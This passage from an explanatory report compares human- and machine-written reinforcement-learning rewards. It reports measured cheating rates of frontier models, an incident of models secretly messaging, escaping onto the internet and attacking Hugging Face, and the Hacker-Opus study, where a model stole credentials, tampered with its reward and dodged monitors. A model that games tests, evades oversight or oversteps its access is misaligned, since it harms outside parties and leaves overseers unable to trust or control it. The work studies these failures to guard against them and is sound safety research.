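over 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, ranking how good each state was. The learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, but only 30% of participants mentioned this. They could have avoided the problem by giving a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, which directly expresses the goal. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added something to guide the agent.

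This result bears on the worry that machines lose human intent, because knowing the goal is evidently not enough to write an objective that captures it. The participants knew exactly what they wanted, and the goal fitted in one sentence, yet about half of them wrote a reward for something else.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards too closely to one way of training. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 over the course of training with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then changed how heavily the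 agents discounted future reward and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

This second fault comes from designing rewards by trial and error, so it probably affects machines as well. A language model that revises its reward after each training run works the same way, and it can try many more rewards on the same algorithm than a person can.

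The 53% figure is the closest thing to an error rate for human authors, but it is not a reliable estimate for the environments that companies train on. Booth and colleagues studied a single game, and their participants worked alone for an hour without review. Professional teams should do better, but most real goals have no exact measure to test a reward against, which makes the job harder. The study also had no machine author doing the same task under the same conditions.

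### A reward that favoured goblins

Flaws in real training can be much harder to see than a wrong number in a grid game. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such flaw from its first signs to its source. After the company released GPT-5.1 in late 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look alarming, but use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated.

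ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

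OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, meaning examples a model learns to imitate, and this reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to curb the habit.

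The harm was trivial, but the flaw's spread was significant because it persisted after the reward that caused it was gone and reached a model for which that reward served no purpose. Counting the effect on later models can make the harm per uncaught flaw much larger than the harm to the first model.

A reviewer who read the instructions for the Nerdy personality would have found a request for playful language, as intended. The problem was a pattern in the scores, and finding it required comparing many outputs. It helped that employees noticed the odd word "goblin" and could search for it. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers would not have produced such a distinctive word and might well have lasted longer.

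This is one of the best-documented reward flaws at a leading company, but it is nearly useless as evidence about either human or machine authors, because OpenAI does not disclose who or what wrote the reward. Rogero describes it as a reward model, but the judgements it learned from could have come from people or from another AI.

### How often current models cheat

Another way to judge training objectives is by the models they produce. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reports how often models try to cheat on its tests. The tests are not part of training, and the models receive no reward for their scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the cheating as evidence of what a model learned earlier, in training environments that were presumably similar to the tests.

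METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its task collections. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench made cheating easier because the model could see the entire scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. If visibility is the reason, how well developers hide the scoring function may matter more than whether a human or a machine wrote it.

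In early examples of reward hacking, such as the boat-racing agent, the agent had no idea what its designers wanted, but that no longer explains the behavior. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On one task, METR also tested added instructions, with 20 runs per prompt. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs the differences may be chance, but the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem. The people who attempted METR's tasks for comparison could earn more money with a higher score, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them.

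These results suggest that stating the intended goal clearly is a small part of writing a good objective. The policy can represent the goal correctly and still do what the checker rewarded in training. An objective with a perfect task description but a weak checker is therefore a bad objective, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

Some of the highest rates come from 2026. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The cheating also spoiled METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete, measured in hours of human work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents in use inside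 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogero quotes its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one group of tasks.

Other tests give much lower figures. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offers 13 models natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. But according to Rogero, models that behaved well on Thaman's standard tasks could start cheating on harder ones. Because a rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, comparing rates between tests is unsafe.

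Gray Swan's benchmark avoids this problem by running 20 models through the same scenarios and reporting the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from TechRadar for the Claude models, and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* for the two worst models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
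| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

This is a snapshot, but it fits with other signs that the best developers have made real progress. Both Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record in June 2026, had the four lowest rates in Gray Swan's test by December. Even the low rates are higher than Gray Swan would like, since agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat on about eight of every 1,000 such tasks.

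METR added a caution in 2025 that applies to these improvements. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. METR's own detection was also imperfect. It used two methods on the same runs from an older Claude model, and of the five cases of cheating they found between them, one method caught four and the other three. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise presents the rates it measured in security exercises as lower bounds.

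AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, and AISI concludes that the details of training have a substantial effect. Gray Swan's table supports this conclusion, since every model in it learned from proxies, yet the worst cheated 78 times as often as the best. These results don't show that authorship explains the variation, because developers also differ in their safeguards, their models and how long they train.

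The improvement also matters because the claim that machine-written objectives are no riskier than human-written ones is easiest to defend when the human-written ones work badly. If careful developers can now get the rate of cheating down to 1%, a change that raised it to 5% would be a serious loss. But machine-written environments may have contributed to the best results, in which case the same figures would show that machine authorship is compatible with a low rate of cheating.

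### What an uncaught flaw can do

Developers sometimes miss serious flaws. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months during training. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI learned of this only when the activity crashed the system in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rogero argues that training had reinforced the behaviour throughout because it produced higher scores.

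An incident like this doesn't prove that flawed objectives caused the later attacks. Researchers at Anthropic tested that possibility in 2026. They took a model in the same class as the company's Opus models and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible picture of an ordinary training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

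Hacker-Opus learned to exploit its environments, and its misbehaviour then spread well beyond them. In simulated security exercises based on real incidents, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole login credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get the answers. In one exercise, the researchers told it that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking an outside company but stopped for ethical reasons. It then attacked that company. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The starting checkpoint, from before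 this training, never carried out an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and where bad behaviour would earn nothing. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring well. The researchers concluded that it would do a wide range of harmful things for reward on the current task, and that reward hacking in training is a plausible factor behind the recent real incidents. The limit on its misbehaviour is only partly reassuring, because it also meant that normal alignment tests gave little sign that anything was wrong.

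For the question of added risk, this is the strongest evidence that a flaw in a training objective can do serious harm. It doesn't show how much harm each flaw does, because the model trained on 80 hackable environments together. The effect might or might not be much weaker if the same 80 were scattered among thousands of sound ones. Comparing the model only with its starting checkpoint also doesn't separate the effect of the loopholes from the effect of the extra reinforcement learning. That would require a second model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the environments.

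Under this mechanism, a policy gets the same reward for using a loophole whether a person or a machine left it. The evidence therefore favours the view that an uncaught flaw does about as much harm in either case, provided people and machines leave similar kinds of loophole. But they could easily differ in how many flaws get through, and that number matters more when each flaw can do more damage.

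In an earlier Anthropic study, however, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its reward and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and, without being trained to, began to deceive people about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming work.

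Surprisingly, models whose training prompts strictly forbade reward hacking ended up far more misaligned than models whose prompts allowed it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Anthropic has used prompts that allow reward hacking, a technique called inoculation prompting, to limit the damage from loopholes it fails to close.

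The harm done by a loophole depends partly on the wording of the task's instructions, which are usually written by whoever writes the environment. An author who habitually adds "do not cheat" to every task but leaves gaps in the checkers would produce the worst combination. A person or a machine might have this habit, but a machine that writes thousands of environments would repeat it more consistently.

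Outside researchers have reproduced only part of this. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at AISI with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, all openly available. They planted three loopholes in programming tasks. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that described the loopholes. They also trained comparison models in the same way with the loopholes closed.

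Reward hacking was easy to reproduce. With the loopholes in the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most training settings. With the documents alone, only the two Olmo models did, not the two GPT-OSS models. Wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the document runs that led to hacking, the rate of bad behaviour averaged over six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The 12.8% came mostly from one test, about framing a colleague, on which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. The comparison model for that run had also drifted slightly toward misalignment, so the loopholes may not have caused all of the increase.

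Two results differ from those of the original study. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misalignment score in two of the models, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise. And when Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the descriptions in the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to hack but became less misaligned. The open models are smaller than Anthropic's and trained on different tasks, so they cannot say which difference matters. The safest reading is that rewarding a model for cheating sometimes makes it much more misaligned in general, but nobody can yet predict when.

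### Who wrote the objectives

Golechha and colleagues built their own environments because they did not know the details of Anthropic's. Readers also cannot tell from the rest of the published record whether a contractor, an employee or a language model wrote a given environment at Anthropic, or what share of GPT-6.2 Astra's environments came from each. People in the industry suspect that contractors use language models for tasks they are supposed to write themselves. The environments treated as the human baseline are therefore a mix of human and machine writing in unknown proportions.

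Mixing makes the two kinds of author look more alike than they are. Let h be the share of human-written objectives that are flawed, a the share of machine-written ones, and m the fraction of the supposedly human baseline that a machine actually wrote. If the hidden machine-written objectives are as flawed as the open ones, then

baseline rate = (1 − m)h + ma

machine rate − baseline rate = (1 − m)(a − h)

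Suppose people write flawed objectives 10% of the time, machines do so 20% of the time, and machines wrote 40% of a baseline that is assumed to be human-written. The baseline rate is then 14%, so the gap appears to be 6 percentage points instead of 10. If machines are the better authors, their measured advantage shrinks by the same proportion. As the machine-written share of the baseline, m, approaches 1, the measured gap disappears whatever the true gap is. A finding that machine-written objectives are "no worse than current practice" may therefore come from comparing them largely with other machine-written objectives.

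The record also lacks totals to compare the reported cases against. Anthropic's researchers had 80 hackable production environments to work with, but without knowing how many they searched to find them, we can't tell how common such environments are. Published cases also include only flaws that somebody noticed and that the company was willing to discuss. An outside evaluator may need permission to publish, as METR did when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

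The trend over time doesn't show whether machine authorship does harm. Machines now write more of the training objectives than they did in 2025, and the best models cheat less, but developers have also improved their monitoring and repaired loopholes, and in 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its environments for a time. Any of these measures could have lowered the rate of cheating by more than machine authorship raised it. The rise in cheating that METR saw in 2025 is equally weak evidence against human authors, since developers were also using more reinforcement learning and giving their models harder tasks.

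Developers hold much of the missing information. They could record who or what wrote each environment, count how often policies exploit it, and compare the human-written environments with the machine-written ones. The comparison could mislead if they give difficult tasks to people and routine ones to machines. Models seem to cheat more on harder tasks, so the human-written environments would look worse even if both authors were equally careful. A fair test would randomly assign tasks of the same difficulty to human and machine authors, then train the same model on each set.

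## Controlled comparison in robotics: rewards written by people and by a language model

Robotics research comes closer to a fair test of human and machine authors, because researchers can change only the reward function and keep the simulated robot, task and learning algorithm the same. In the best-known such experiment, Eureka (2023), Ma and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model far weaker than current ones, to write the rewards. Robots trained with these rewards scored higher on most tasks than robots trained with expert-written ones, and later results are mostly similar. It is less clear whether the robots also behaved as people intended, because few of these studies measured it.

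### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues adapted an older definition of what a reward designer is trying to do. A reward design problem has four parts:

- a world model M, which specifies the situations a robot can be in, the actions it can take and what those actions do;
- a space of possible reward functions;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy A(R);
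- a fitness function F, which gives any policy a single score.

The designer looks for the reward function R that makes F(A(R)) as high as possible.

A robot trained directly on F often gets too little feedback to learn from. In one Eureka task, a pair of robot hands must bring a kettle's spout to a bucket. F is 1 if the spout ends up within 0.05 units of the bucket and 0 otherwise. A robot that starts by moving at random almost never scores 1, so a designer adds rewards for partial progress, such as getting a hand near the kettle's handle.

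Under this definition, a good reward is one that leads to a high F. If a robot reaches a high F by dangerous means and F doesn't measure the danger, the reward still counts as good.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator code that defines what the robot can observe. It then writes 16 candidate reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
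3. The fitness function scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. A script summarises that training run in text, listing the fitness score and the value of each part of the reward at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 reads the best reward and the summary, then writes 16 revised candidates.

Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, each lasting five rounds, so GPT-4 wrote up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidate rewards for each task.

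One of their examples involves a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first reward depended only on how closely the object matched the target, and the resulting policy scored 9.29. After reading the summary, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities, and the score rose to 10.43. But the code doesn't match the description. For any speed v above 5, it subtracts

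e^(−10(v − 5))

This penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, but falls to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and to less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so spinning the object very fast is barely penalized. Eureka had no basis for rejecting the revision, because the score went up and no step in the loop checks whether a reward written by GPT-4 has its intended effect.

### Results against expert rewards

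Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 types of robot, including four-legged robots, a drone and several dexterous hands. The human-written rewards came with the two benchmarks, whose designers were active reinforcement learning researchers. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in the other. In the paper's summary, they describe the combined result, 24 of 29 tasks or 83%, as outperforming human experts.

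The average improvement was 52%, based on a normalised score:

(F with the machine's reward − F with no designed reward) / |F with the human reward − F with no designed reward|

"No designed reward" means training on F alone. A score of 1 matches the human reward as long as that reward beats training on F alone. A few scores were extremely high, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Without the limit, one machine-written reward for opening a cabinet drawer, which scored 11.98, would have added about 38 percentage points to the average by itself, instead of about 7.

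When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the text summary, the average normalised score on the first nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

GPT-4's rewards differed in substance from the experts'. Ma and colleagues calculated both rewards at every step of a training run and found that they were usually only weakly correlated, especially on harder tasks. Some machine-written rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones and still performed much better. One of these was the drawer reward, with a correlation of −0.30. It includes the term e^(20d), where d is how far the drawer is open. At d = 0.39, where F counts the task as done, this term is worth about 2,400. The two terms for holding the handle properly are worth at most 1 each, so the robot earns almost nothing for how it opens the drawer.

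A low correlation means that a developer can't assume a machine-written reward will encourage the same behaviour as the human-written one it replaces. It is not in itself a sign of misalignment, because two rewards can give different numbers at each step and still produce the same behaviour, and the human reward may be the worse of the two.

### Why this is not a clean test of authorship

People wrote every fitness function in the experiment, so the results provide no evidence about what happens when a machine also decides what counts as success.

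Eureka also searched directly for rewards that scored well on the measure later used to evaluate them. Its rewards performed worse than the human ones on both benchmarks in the first round and overtook them only in later rounds. With enough attempts, even an author whose rewards rarely beat the expert's is likely to produce one that does. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 400 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. The experts may well have used trial and error, but the experiment did not give them a comparable search. A fairer comparison would give a person the same number of training runs, or judge both authors on a measure that neither had used.

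Ma and colleagues did not change the learning algorithm's settings, which had been tuned for the human-written rewards and so favoured them. This makes Eureka's success more impressive, though it probably doesn't outweigh the advantage of 400 attempts.

The most serious limitation for alignment is that F measured task success, not safety. For a humanoid robot told to run as fast as possible, F was its forward speed, so a dangerous or absurd way of moving could get an excellent score.

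### What human feedback and human drafts added

Ma and colleagues examined this problem by replacing the fitness function with a person. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward for the running humanoid, and the person watched the trained robot and commented in everyday language. With the first reward, the robot moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, it moved its legs alternately but kept its body very low, like a duck. With the next reward, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then wrote a reward to discourage hopping but left out the earlier penalty for a low body, and the person asked for it back.

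The researchers showed 20 students from outside the project a video of the final robot, trained with human feedback, and one of the robot trained with Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower. Because F was forward speed, the automatic search would have ranked the preferred robot's reward below the other.

This is good evidence that a fitness function can miss part of what people want, but the study compares only two robots on one task. GPT-4 wrote both rewards, so the study shows the value of human feedback, not human authorship.

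Another experiment started the search from a human-written reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. On every task tested, the resulting reward did better than both the original human reward and the one Eureka had found on its own. On the kettle task, training with the human reward gave a success rate of 11%. GPT-4 kept the same measurements, changed their scales and weights, and raised the success rate to 91% in one round. On a task of throwing an object from one hand to the other, the success rate rose from 33% to 64%.

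Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying what a reward should measure but less good at combining the measurements. This fits the survey of reward designers, in which people who knew the goal exactly still wrote rewards for something else. If Ma and colleagues are right, it makes sense for a person to choose the measurements and a machine to tune how they are combined. Tuning can still lose some of the person's intent, because giving a measurement a very small weight has almost the same effect as leaving it out.

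### Whether the advantage held up

The advantage in task success seems to depend on how good the human reward is. *RF-Agent* (2026) reran Eureka on two-handed tasks from the same benchmark and split them by how well the human rewards worked. On three of the tasks with good human rewards (placing an object, opening a bottle and stacking blocks), Eureka reached less than half the performance achieved with those rewards. All the language-model methods performed well on the tasks where the human rewards did badly. A benchmark's average therefore depends partly on how many of its human rewards are weak.

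*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written and machine-written rewards on a robot hand that must keep turning an object without dropping it. In simulation, the best policy trained on the human reward completed 4.92 rotations per episode. With rewards from five language models, the best policies completed between 5.26 and 5.48, but they kept going for only 22.9 to 24.4 seconds of a possible 30, compared with 27.2 for the human reward. The fitness function used in the search counted successful turns, so it favored a secure grip only indirectly. The weakness apparently didn't carry over to a real hand, where the paper reports that the policy trained on a machine-written reward was both faster and more stable.

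People still contributed a lot to these machine-written rewards. With Eureka's original prompts, none of the five models produced a reward that led to even a fifth of a rotation per episode. All five succeeded once the researchers listed every available variable and let each model set the sizes of a bonus for success and a penalty for ending early.

### Adding safety to the instructions

Omissions from a fitness function are harder to ignore when the policy runs on a physical robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to *Eureka* published a year later, notes that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. A search for high scores therefore favours rewards without safety terms. *DrEureka* addresses this by prompting GPT-4 to include terms for stability and smooth movement. It also varies the simulator's physics during training,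 such as friction, to help the policy cope with real conditions.

They then tested the policies on a real four-legged robot, which was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second.

| Author of the reward | Variation in the physics | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Chosen by the experts | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, without the safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with the safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
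| GPT-4, with the safety instruction | Chosen by the experts | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with the safety instruction | Chosen by GPT-4 | 1.66 |

The second and third rows suggest that the safety instruction enabled the robot to walk, and nearly as fast as the experts' robot. But each row uses only one reward, so some of the difference could be luck in the search. The first and fourth rows come closest to isolating the effect of who wrote the reward, because both use the experts' choice of physics. Their speeds are almost the same, and the difference is well within the variation between trials. GPT-4's clearest advantage over the experts therefore came from its choice of physics rather than its reward.

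The same language model could thus write a useless reward or a good one, depending on whether a person remembered to mention safety. Adding that instruction takes little effort, but it helps only with dangers that somebody thinks to mention.

### Measuring unintended behaviour

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unintended behaviour. It compares human-written rewards with those from Eureka and a new system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. GPT-5 wrote the rewards for both automatic systems. Eureka gave it numerical summaries of training, while RDA also gave it images of the trained robot and asked it to identify where the behaviour departed from the instructions.

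The study reports success at each task separately from alignment, which is how closely the robot followed its instructions. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged alignment from videos. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
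| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The machine-written rewards did better on both measures, which favours machine authorship. But the judge could give a robot a low alignment mark either for failing to reach the goal or for reaching it in the wrong way. The human rewards for the humanoid usually led to failure, while Eureka's rewards more often led the robot to reach the goal in the wrong way. In one task, the robot had to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, it threw the package to the target.

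A developer who checks only whether the package arrived will notice when the robot fails to deliver it, but will approve the robot that throws it. Eureka's rewards could therefore be better on average and still add risk, if more of their flaws pass this kind of check. Lee and colleagues don't report how often successful robots misbehaved under human-written rewards and under Eureka's, so we can't tell whether this is the case.

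The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human experts. The humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote some based on its task definitions. The experts had designed their rewards without seeing the exact wording that the judge later applied.

Comparing Eureka with RDA is more informative, because the same model wrote the rewards for both with the same computing budget. Lee and colleagues added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, plugging in a charger and delivering the package. Letting each search continue from its best earlier policy raised average alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Letting GPT-5 examine the robot's behaviour then raised it to 0.82. In one round of the package task, GPT-5 detected that the robot was pushing with its torso and changed the reward so that forward movement counted only when both hands touched the box.

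This suggests that much of Eureka's misalignment came from judging policies by numbers alone, and that better feedback can reduce it without a person writing the reward. To limit bias, Lee and colleagues used one model to review the behaviour during the search and another to judge it afterwards. One reason for caution is that both models came from the same company and could still overlook the same faults.

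Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, avoided some of these problems. They asked a language model to write rewards that would train a driver in a racing game to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Their system had no fitness function to guide its search. A second model compared the trained drivers in pairs, and a person commented on the best one after each of four rounds. They compared the resulting drivers with GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long period.

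The final test measured how long each driver spent in contact with other cars and how long it spent off the track, partly because some drivers had learned to take illegal shortcuts. A driver passed if it did no worse on either measure than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers. This favoured the experts, since all five passed by definition.

| How the researchers produced the rewards | Drivers that passed | Drivers that beat GT Sophy |
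|---|---|---|
| Several candidates per round, with human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several candidates per round, with feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A language model can evidently write rewards that respect rules it was given only in words, and those rewards sometimes produce a better driver than the experts' rewards did. But without human feedback, seven of the ten drivers broke the limits. The difference between 10 of 10 complying with feedback and 3 of 10 without it is hard to attribute to chance, although one of the researchers supplied all the feedback and the study covered only one car and one track. Feedback also seems to have mattered more for compliance than a wider search, since eight drivers complied with only one candidate reward per round.

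In these experiments, people often contributed only a fitness function, a sentence about safety or a few comments on a video. Some developers are now trying to remove even that. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system in which a language model works out its own performance measures from a description of the task, then uses them to choose among the rewards it writes. This saves people work but removes a check on the model's understanding of the task. The Gran Turismo researchers found the seven bad drivers because they had set limits on collisions and time off the track. If a model chose the measures and left out those limits, the same drivers could pass.

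## Controlled comparison in language models: hand-made and self-made training environments

In most of the robotics experiments, people supplied the measure of success or commented on the results. EvoEnv, which Shi and colleagues built at Tencent, leaves less to people, because the model writes both the problems it trains on and the scorers. Shi and colleagues compared this with training on hand-written environments, and the self-made environments produced the better model in all three cases. However, the two sets of environments also differed in ways other than who wrote them, and the tests measured reasoning ability, not alignment.

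### What the model writes

An EvoEnv environment is a short Python program with three parts. The generator G takes a random seed σ and a difficulty level δ, and returns a problem z with its reference answer a. The prompt renderer Π turns the problem into text x. The scorer S compares the solver's response y with the reference answer:

(z, a) = G(σ, δ)

x = Π(z)

reward = S(y, z, a)

The paper's simplest example is sorting. At difficulty 5, the generator might pick 42, 7, 93, 15 and 8, and Python's built-in sorting function sorts them to get the reference answer, 7, 8, 15, 42, 93. The renderer writes "Sort:" followed by the unsorted numbers. The scorer returns 1 if the response contains exactly the right list and 0 otherwise. Every new seed gives a new problem, so one program can supply as many problems as training requires.

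A model can write a reliable test of something it does badly. Shi and colleagues rely on the fact that writing a procedure is often easier than carrying it out. For example, a model can write a correct sorting program and still make mistakes when it sorts a long list by reasoning in text. For other tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding one. A program can pick a few numbers, add them up and hide them among others. The solver may have to search for a long time to find numbers that give that total, but the scorer only has to add. The human-written environments in *RLVE* use the same approach. One program generates a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original, so the program never has to solve an integral.

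This limits what the experiment can show about lost human intent. Almost everyone agrees on what it means to sort a list, so the model has little to decide about what counts as success. Shi and colleagues accept that their results don't establish the same for open-ended judgement or human preferences.

### How an environment gets into training

The same model writes the environments and solves the problems. Before a new environment can train the solver, it must pass four tests that the researchers designed. The first is mechanical validation, which has five levels:

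1. The code parses and contains the required parts.
2. It runs on several seeds and difficulty settings.
3. The same seed always gives the same problem, prompt and reference answer.
4. Different seeds and difficulty settings give different problems.
5. The scorer accepts the reference answer and rejects altered or malformed ones, and the code that reads responses doesn't leak the hidden answer.

A program can pass all five levels and still compute something other than what its prompt specifies. The model therefore reviews the code three times, looking at sample problems, their reference answers and the scorer's outputs on test inputs. A single rejection excludes the environment. If each review independently missed half of the faulty programs, only one in eight would pass all three. Reviews by one model probably tend to miss the same faults, so the real benefit is likely smaller, although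 an audit found that the combined verdicts mostly agreed with a stronger model's.

The difficulty test gives the solver one attempt at each of eight problems and keeps a task only if the solver gets at least one right and at least one wrong. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from, as well as some broken scorers, such as one that accepts every answer. The test is much less useful for catching loopholes. If the solver has started to use a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, the chance that the shortcut appears at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, and even then the test would record it as a correct answer.

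Finally, a novelty test compares the new environment with those already admitted. A separate model converts the prompt and the code into lists of numbers, which a program uses to measure their similarity to earlier prompts and code. The average of the highest prompt similarity and the highest code similarity must stay below 0.8. Without this test, the model could keep submitting the first template that worked, perhaps with a different story.

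### Keeping the reviewer and the scorer out of reach

The model also receives a reward for writing environments. It loses points for code that fails the early levels and gains points for novelty. An environment that passes all five levels earns a bonus, which is highest when the solver gets about 30% of the environment's problems right. The reviewers decide only whether the environment enters the training pool, and their verdict does not affect the reward.

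Shi and colleagues kept the reviewer's verdict out of the reward so that training would not teach the model to please the reviewer. If approval earned reward, the model could get it by writing correct code or by writing code whose faults the reviewer tends to miss. However, under this design the model can earn full reward for a subtly wrong environment even after the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer also still has some influence, because the model sees admitted environments as examples after they are no longer used for training. The model may therefore pick up habits the reviewer approves of, though it is not directly rewarded for them.

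EvoEnv freezes an environment's scoring code once the environment enters the pool, so the solver can change its response but not the reference answer or the rule for comparing the two. In R-Zero, an earlier system, the model invents questions and takes its own most common answer as correct, so a confident mistake can become the standard for later training. Frozen code prevents the standard from drifting with the model's answers. But the same model wrote that code, so it is an external check only after admission, and a bug that passes the tests is frozen too. EvoEnv limits the damage by retiring environments after a fixed amount of use.

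### Results on three models

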